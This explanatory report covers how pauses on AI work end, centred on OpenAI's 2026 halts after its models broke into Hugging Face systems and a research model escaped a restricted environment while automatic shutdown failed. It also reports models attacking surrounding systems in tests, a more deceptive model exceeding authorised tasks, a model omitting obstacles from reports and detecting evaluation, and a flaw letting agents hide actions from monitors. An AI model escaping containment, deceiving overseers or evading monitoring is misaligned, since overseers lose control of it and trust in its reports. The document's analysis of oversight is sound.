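OpenAI did not learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI later deactivated. In a technical report, the company called the research model the main driver. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, models had sometimes earned rewards after getting around obstacles in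 unintended ways.

OpenAI therefore had at least two problems to fix. The models had been able to get out of the research environment, and training had probably made them more inclined to try. OpenAI could test the environment directly, but showing that a model no longer has a tendency is much harder.

OpenAI halted research jobs that ran code or used internet tools, but soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed more changes first.

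OpenAI used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to secure and test its research environments and to monitor more of its work. It announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and gave its length but not its dates. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

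Some of the measures OpenAI added had no end date. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping by default is sensible when a model can do damage faster than people can investigate.

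OpenAI said that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is doing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

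### Astra and the largest training run

OpenAI halted Astra in August after a test result, not an accident. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

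OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. These controls were fairly specific, and each team could work towards meeting them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quoted Altman as saying OpenAI needed "a little longer" to release the model safely.

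Eleven days later, many Astra jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research into the secure environments first. Starting with that research avoids a problem with the recombinant DNA moratorium, which also halted experiments that could have shown how dangerous the work was.

The largest planned run had a vaguer condition, more evidence of alignment. OpenAI was doing smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behavior and check its safeguards, but it did not say what results would be enough.

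OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had required it to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had a good reason, because the Hugging Face incident had happened during internal testing and OpenAI wanted rules that covered training as well as release. But a company that revises its rules during a halt can also make the halt easier to end. OpenAI's stated changes in August all made the rules stricter, which is reassuring, although outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of how it applied them.

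OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after saying it was on hold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said the company had first put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's explanation for restarting emphasized the training environment more than the August condition had. OpenAI also published evidence about alignment, but it concerned Astra, and the large run was for future versions of Astra. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, models faced very hard tasks and had an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In tests of whether people could trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

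These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and a model that behaves well can still change as training continues. The results were a reasonable argument for releasing Astra but a weaker one for restarting a bigger training run.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than a month after it began pausing work on it.

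OpenAI lifted the halt with conditions, some of which affected customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### The second escape

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot, apparently for help with a research question. That made the incident less serious than the one in July, but it still exposed a problem with OpenAI's ability to stop its own models.

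The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. It was broader than the August pause, covering training, testing and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. The large run presumably stopped again, if it was still going. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that its fixes worked and finishing more adversarial testing, in which people or AI systems try to defeat the safeguards. It would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment training instead.

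The announcement set no date for restarting, as Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) noted. Le Recul also reported that OpenAI released another model with a Critical cyber rating four days into the pause. The release would have been consistent with the pause's terms, which covered research and not products.

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter standard, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

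Training resumed three days later, on 1 October. The pause lasted six days from its announcement, or 11 from the escape. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own restricted environments before it resumed training. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in widely used compression software, and OpenAI reported it to the software's maintainers. This test was more demanding than checking whether the September failure could happen again, because the agents were looking for new ways out.

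The biggest lasting change was that frontier models would now train without internet access. After July, OpenAI had cut the number of connections its training systems could use but kept some for purposes such as record-keeping and authentication. *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company intends to keep blocking access until it is satisfied with its safeguards.

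When the pause ended, a narrower halt on internet access during frontier model training replaced it. This halt has no end date, and OpenAI will decide when its safeguards are good enough to lift it. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the halt to a series of incidents, and it may still last because another incident would be embarrassing. But if offline training produces worse models, OpenAI will have a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

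OpenAI's approach resembles the Boeing 787's return to service because in both cases engineers contained a failure without removing its cause. But a capable model, unlike a battery fire, might try to get around its containment. The first fixes after July soon proved inadequate, as did the first modifications to the Comet. Cutting the internet connection is a stronger measure because it doesn't depend on predicting what a model will try. It works only if the environment is actually offline, though, and the September model was also supposed to be offline.

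In November OpenAI described its standing safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, the system is supposed to stop the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, OpenAI also has a mechanism to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, down from more than two hours in September.

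Controls like these can loosen after a halt. IT Brief UK reported that in another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model when problems emerged, added safeguards and restored limited access. The company said it had deliberately made the first controls conservative and had since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines for similar reasons, but took over two years to start doing so.

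### What outsiders could check

More information is public about OpenAI's pauses than about many industrial halts. The company published its reasons for each pause, some of its test results and a technical report on the July incident. It also chose to disclose the failed shutdown in September.

Outsiders could not see whether a training run had stopped, what had restarted or whether the new controls worked. 刘 reported that after the August announcement, online commenters asked what evidence would let them confirm that OpenAI had met its conditions. Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

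The marketing theory is hard to disprove from outside, but a company trying to look careful would be unlikely to report that its automatic shutdown had failed. The lack of verification is a stronger objection, because it applies even if everyone at OpenAI was honest. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. It lost $12.3 billion from operations in the second quarter of 2026, and investors were disappointed with its revenue growth.

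In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. But neither its August announcements nor *Path to Astra* gave any outside body a say in when training would resume. NASA could also overrule its outside reviewers after the Columbia accident, but the public at least learned which conditions NASA had not fully met.

The closest equivalent at OpenAI was a pilot review earlier in 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified the fixes, BNN Bloomberg reported. The review was separate from the September pause, but it shows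 that outsiders can find real problems if a company gives them access. Asking them to check the fixes before a restart would be a fairly small extra step.

### How OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

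OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, said that stricter requirements were slowing releases.

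OpenAI ended this halt by abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra, much as UPS ended its MD-11 grounding by abandoning the plane. OpenAI had another model to sell, so nobody had to decide whether Astra had become safe enough. It did something similar with the research model from the July incident, which it deactivated, and with the model that escaped in September.

Giving up a model is easier than giving up a fleet of aircraft, because an AI developer can often train a replacement within weeks or months, and customers may hardly notice that a version is missing. A refusal to release a model is therefore one of the more credible parts of a company's safety policy. Outsiders can also test the replacement once it is public.

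The risk is that a developer keeps trying until something passes. Suppose a test wrongly approves an unsafe model one time in ten, and a developer trains five unsafe models in a row, discarding each one that fails. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A developer that learns from each failure should do better than this, since its next model may actually be safer. But the developer could learn mainly how to pass the test. Good results are also weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, a report on its safety testing, found more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in a review.

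### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

OpenAI stopped work under its framework and then began revising the framework. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026, before it had publicly used it.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone if rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest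 security standards without government help.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals. TIME reported that it also still committed to delaying development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

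Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without a clear trigger for stopping, danger could increase gradually without ever reaching a point at which the company had to act. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February change, and that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

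Critics can also point out that competition is exactly the situation a promise to pause was meant for, since a company has little need to bind itself to stop when stopping wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. If the promise no longer holds once rivals get close, it gave the people who relied on it in 2023 less assurance than they thought.

Anthropic's argument is still partly right, because a company that paused alone for a long time could lose its position and do little to reduce the overall danger. But OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can pause briefly without losing its position. It stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, held back its largest run for longer and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Competition therefore seems a weak reason to drop a promise to pause for a few weeks, but a much better reason to drop a promise to pause until a hard scientific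 problem is solved. A revised policy could have kept the promise of short pauses and made the longer one depend on what others did.

Both companies have since put more emphasis on slowing down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman backed him, according to TechSpot. In a policy statement, OpenAI said it would push for compatible international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

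## How have governments lifted halts on AI products?

OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming work in 2026, but when a government imposes a halt, someone outside the company decides what has to change, and the company may lose customers until it makes the changes. Most government halts on AI products have ended within three months. Two big exceptions are Italy's block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis, which was still in force when the business closed.

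Each of these halts covered a product, a use of personal data or, in one case, a field of research. None stopped frontier model training in general, so they are only a partial guide to how a broad AI pause would end.

### Italy's nine conditions for ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The bug had caught the Garante's attention, but the regulator also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was training models on their data or given a legal basis for doing so. Its other objections were that ChatGPT made false statements about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

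The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Read literally, the order also covered Italians' data in OpenAI's training sets, but the company did not stop developing models.

OpenAI's managers met the regulator by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The first seven were due by 30 April and the other two later. The halt would be suspended from the day OpenAI met the first seven. On 28 April OpenAI reported what it had done, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

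| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | Position on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data | 30 April | Published |
| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Online form |
| Let people correct false information about them, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Form for requests, but still researching correction |
| Show the privacy notice before sign-up and to returning users | 30 April | Links added |
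| Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Switched to "legitimate interest" |
| Let users object to training on their own data | 30 April | Online form |
| Ask users' ages and turn away minors | 30 April | Asked ages, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed parental consent |
| Plan a system to verify ages | 31 May, in use by 30 September | Deferred |
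| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May | Deferred |

ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, after about four weeks. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had "met or clarified" the regulator's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). That description was fair, because the age check was looser than the one in the order and the company had not worked out how to correct false statements. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the changes also applied to people outside Italy, and in some cases outside Europe.

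The order ended quickly partly because OpenAI could meet nearly all its requirements by rewriting web pages and adding forms, and had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy to win back. The order also made the lift close to automatic, because the Garante did not have to vote again once OpenAI complied. It let ChatGPT return on the day it received OpenAI's account of the changes. Some airworthiness directives work similarly, except that the FAA approves the repair method first.

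Garante Privacy, the regulator, explained in *ChatGPT* (2023) that meeting the first seven conditions would remove the urgency behind the order, though its investigation would continue. This seems a sensible way to separate an emergency from a long legal dispute, but it meant that OpenAI regained its Italian users before it had to meet the two slowest conditions.

### What happened to the deferred conditions

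On 31 May, OpenAI sent the regulator several options for verifying ages. On 29 September, a day before the system was due to be in use, OpenAI said it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to do the checks.

The information campaign went worse. By the deadline OpenAI had given a newspaper interview, bought space in two papers and put up a web page, and it wanted to make a video with the Garante. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand, which the order required. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on television and radio. In June the Garante said the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and refused to let the company use its logo.

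The Garante had kept the power to take further urgent action, but it did not block ChatGPT again. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including its failure to run the campaign properly, and ordered it to run another for six months. OpenAI argued that it had been given little more than a month, had few staff and had at worst misread the order. The Garante rejected this defence and treated the breach as serious because the campaign had been a condition for ChatGPT's return.

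In the same decision, the regulator described the problem of inaccurate personal information, one of the original reasons for the halt, as far from solved. It passed the problem to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI by then had its European base in Ireland.

That move to Ireland also led a court to annul the fine. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled on 18 March 2026 that the Garante should have handed over the whole case at that point, and annulled both the fine and the order for a new campaign. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

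PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that an appeal to Italy's highest court was still possible in June. It also reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, worry that nobody may be able to punish what OpenAI did before it had a European base, because the ruling took the case from Italy without establishing that Ireland could punish it.

The judgment did not affect the 2023 halt. The court also noted that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures against companies based elsewhere in the EU. The GDPR limits such measures to three months, so a similar Italian halt on ChatGPT today would expire by default, unlike the 2023 halt, which had no end date.

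Italy got more from the halt, which produced most of the required changes in four weeks, than from the fine, which took 19 months to impose and has so far produced nothing. But a regulator that lets a product return before every condition is met needs a credible way to enforce the remaining ones, and in Italy that was mainly the fine.

### Meta's training data in Brazil and Europe

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI. It set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta disobeyed. The authority was worried that Meta had explained the practice poorly, made it hard to opt out and included children's posts. The order covered only the use of data, but Meta then also suspended some of its generative AI features in Brazil.

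The ANPD lifted the halt on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Under the plan, Meta would notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler opt-out form, and exclude data from the accounts of users under 18 until the ANPD reached a final decision. Like the Italian regulator, the ANPD lifted the main restriction before finishing its case, but it kept a narrower halt on the data it considered most sensitive, which protected children more than a promise to deal with the problem later would have.

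Meta paused similar plans in Europe for much longer. In June 2024, after pressure from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, it agreed not to train language models on public posts by adults in the EU and neighbouring countries. The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion, which the board gave that December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, better ways to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

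Meta's halt lasted two months in Brazil and nearly a year in Europe, though the practice at issue was much the same. The European halt probably lasted longer largely because regulators there were also trying to settle a general question about AI training. Meta had to wait for their opinion on that question, which should be useful in later cases.

In August 2024 the Irish regulator also asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the case ended in September. X and Meta could still train on other data, so both could keep developing their models.

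### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found problems with its privacy policy and recommended that the company suspend the app while it fixed them. DeepSeek accepted, and the app disappeared from South Korean app stores on 15 February. The halt was narrow because people who had already installed the app could keep using it and anyone could use the website.

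On 24 April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, and had passed users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts earlier that month, and the commission told it to delete those it had already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. The halt had lasted about ten weeks.

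Italy's halt on the same product, by contrast, was still in place in March 2026, more than a year after it began, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The Forum attributed the continuing ban to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

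The technology and the complaints were similar in both countries, so the main difference seems to be that DeepSeek cooperated with one regulator and denied the other's authority. The Garante had also shown with ChatGPT that it would lift a halt quickly for a company that made changes. Even a halt with easy conditions will continue if the company would rather lose the market than meet them.

### The blocks on Grok

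Around the start of 2026, users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. X had restricted image generation to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

All three countries lifted their blocks within about three weeks:

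- **The Philippines** agreed to restore access after xAI undertook to remove the image-editing tools that had raised concerns, particularly about child safety.
- **Malaysia** restored access on 23 January, after X told the communications regulator that it had added safeguards. The regulator said it would keep monitoring.
- **Indonesia** lifted its block conditionally on 1 February, after X sent the communications ministry a letter describing its measures. The ministry said it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

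The companies could meet these demands quickly because they could restrict the dangerous function, image editing, and leave the rest of the chatbot running, much as a drug regulator can stop only the highest dose in a trial. The governments also risked little by lifting the blocks early, since they could restore them within hours.

But governments lifted the halts largely on the basis of what the companies said they had done, and left most of the checking until afterwards. This is more defensible for a chatbot than for an aircraft, because a regulator can test a chatbot from any computer. Lifting a halt before most of the checking still exposes people to harm if the safeguards fail, and a victim can't easily get a fake image removed once it has spread.

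### How Cruise's suspension outlasted its robotaxis

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department also said Cruise had not initially shown it video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver.

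The suspension had no end date. The department said it had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement, and would not approve an application until it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. It was therefore clear who could lift the suspension, but the decision depended partly on whether the department could trust the company again. Three Mile Island's owner had faced the same difficulty after its operators cheated in exams.

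Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the United States two days later. It changed the cars' software, and its chief executive resigned. During 2024 it returned to some cities with human drivers behind the wheel. In November it admitted giving federal safety regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

On 10 December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. California had not restored the driverless permits, so the halt ended after nearly 14 months because GM abandoned the business.

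It's hard to say how much of this the suspension caused. Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash, and General Motors might have given up anyway. But the halt applied only to Cruise, so its main rival, Waymo, kept carrying passengers and gained more than a year on it. Unlike an aircraft maker facing a long grounding, which usually has other models to sell and airlines that need the grounded one back, Cruise had no other product to sell, and its customers could use a different app. A halt meant only to make a young company safer can therefore determine whether it survives.

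### The pause in cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited a source who said Anthropic had been holding off since October. Google had also almost stopped its work in November, according to the report. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

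In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. The statement did not announce a pause or mention terms for ending one.

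No terms for resuming are public. The NSA has not published an end date, a test or a procedure, and it did not answer Reuters' questions. It has shared proposed rules with the companies, which could:

- require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- limit how far customers can use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption;
- give the NSA the first look at any significant findings.

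These rules might become the conditions for resuming, or they might replace the pause with a lasting restriction. Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The last comparable American attempt was an effort in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption, which eventually failed.

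It is also unclear who could lift the halt. If it is only a request, each company could legally resume work whenever it chose, though the companies seem unlikely to defy the NSA. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "who sees what when" was a decision for the government.

An obvious condition for resuming the research would be that banks, governments and internet companies had replaced the vulnerable encryption with newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, but other organisations could take much longer, and waiting for the slowest could keep the research on hold for years.

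A long pause would also harm security. The joint statement argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and noted that American companies are not the only ones doing research. Foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. But VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the American work and use it to break encryption. A short pause to improve security at the companies would address that fear without leaving defenders uninformed for long, but only if someone decides what level of security is enough.

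The NSA may influence AI releases as well as cryptography. VandeHei reported that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or describe what their developers had to do to get them approved. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether these secret halts have ended, or on what terms. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models openly.

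## What conditions for ending do proposals for a wider AI pause set?

Government halts on AI have been narrow so far. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much wider ones, which would stop work on the most capable models at every company and sometimes in every country. They have focused mostly on what should stop and how to check that it has, and less on the conditions for restarting. Those conditions range from six months passing to a scientific consensus that could take decades.

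In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, the group organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task.

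Two other proposals are more detailed. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause together whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

| Proposal | What would stop | Condition for restarting | Who judges | If nobody acts |
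|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nobody named | Developers can resume after six months |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Work on a model that failed its tests, and on similar models | A safety threshold | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Pause continues |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Ban continues |
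| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Superintelligence can be developed safely | The United States and China, at first | Halt continues |

### Six months or a consensus

Of the four proposals, only the 2023 letter set a date for ending the pause, and that was the earliest it could end. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wrote that powerful AI should be developed only once people were confident that its risks were manageable. But they did not clearly make either a condition for resuming, and they did not say who would decide. Developers who paused could have resumed that autumn without any protocols and still have done what the letter asked.

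No leading developer announced a pause in response. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. It says models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The argument is fair for research but weaker for rules, because developers began publishing their safety frameworks later in 2023 and evidently didn't need better models to do so.

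The conditions in the 2025 statement, by contrast, concern things that matter, but it's hard to tell when they are met. Its signatories want the ban to stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". A poll could measure public support, but somebody would have to choose the question and decide how much support is enough. Scientists are far from a consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

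One advantage of requiring public support to lift a ban on superintelligence is that it would prevent a complaint made about the whaling halt. Whaling countries felt cheated when that halt, which had been justified by science, continued for ethical reasons. With a superintelligence ban on these terms, everyone would know from the start that the public could refuse to lift it.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

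Coordinated pausing resembles an aircraft grounding more than a moratorium, since a specific finding would set it off. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
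3. Other developers hear about the result and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett don't define the safety threshold for ending a pause, and they expect that whoever applies it will need discretion. They suggest setting it higher than the threshold that triggers a pause, so that a model would have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This seems sensible, because with a single threshold a developer could make a small adjustment, pass narrowly and fail again with the next version.

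The proposed pause has four versions, which differ mainly in who decides when it ends. Developers could each decide for themselves, decide together under a contract, or leave the decision to an auditor that tests every developer's models. In the fourth, the law would require pauses and a regulator would end them on the auditor's advice.

The first version resembles OpenAI's 2026 pauses, and Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the others to it. Without a shared commitment, they expect the other developers to resume before the one whose model failed. A contract would address this, but a developer could still pay the penalty and carry on. Competitors who jointly decide when to stop and restart may also break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals.

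Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, partly because it is easier to set up than a law. Developers would promise not to resume without the auditor's permission. They might not agree to this, because a pause could cost a company billions of dollars and the auditor's decision would often be a judgement call. If developers used several auditors instead, a developer that was behind might welcome a failed test, because the resulting pause would give it time to catch up.

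### A treaty with two gatekeepers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, want a halt that lasts until the risks are solved, "potentially decades". Their proposed treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

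The treaty would also restrict research, so that developers could not get around the limit with better algorithms. Governments would locate AI chips and put them in monitored buildings to make cheating difficult. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside those buildings.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The parties could change the training limits after the treaty took effect, so they could lift the halt in stages. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the number of countries that must agree to a change small, so that the parties can adapt the treaty quickly. With two members, though, either could presumably block a change. Persuading two governments is in one sense a lower bar than the whaling commission's three-quarters majority, but these two rarely trust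 each other.

Finke lists three of the conditions for ending the halt that Scher and colleagues propose:

- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a global AI project, under international monitoring, that proceeds with due caution.

The last of these would move development into a single project, and everyone else would presumably still face limits. So the halt might never end for private companies, even if humanity resumed development through that project.

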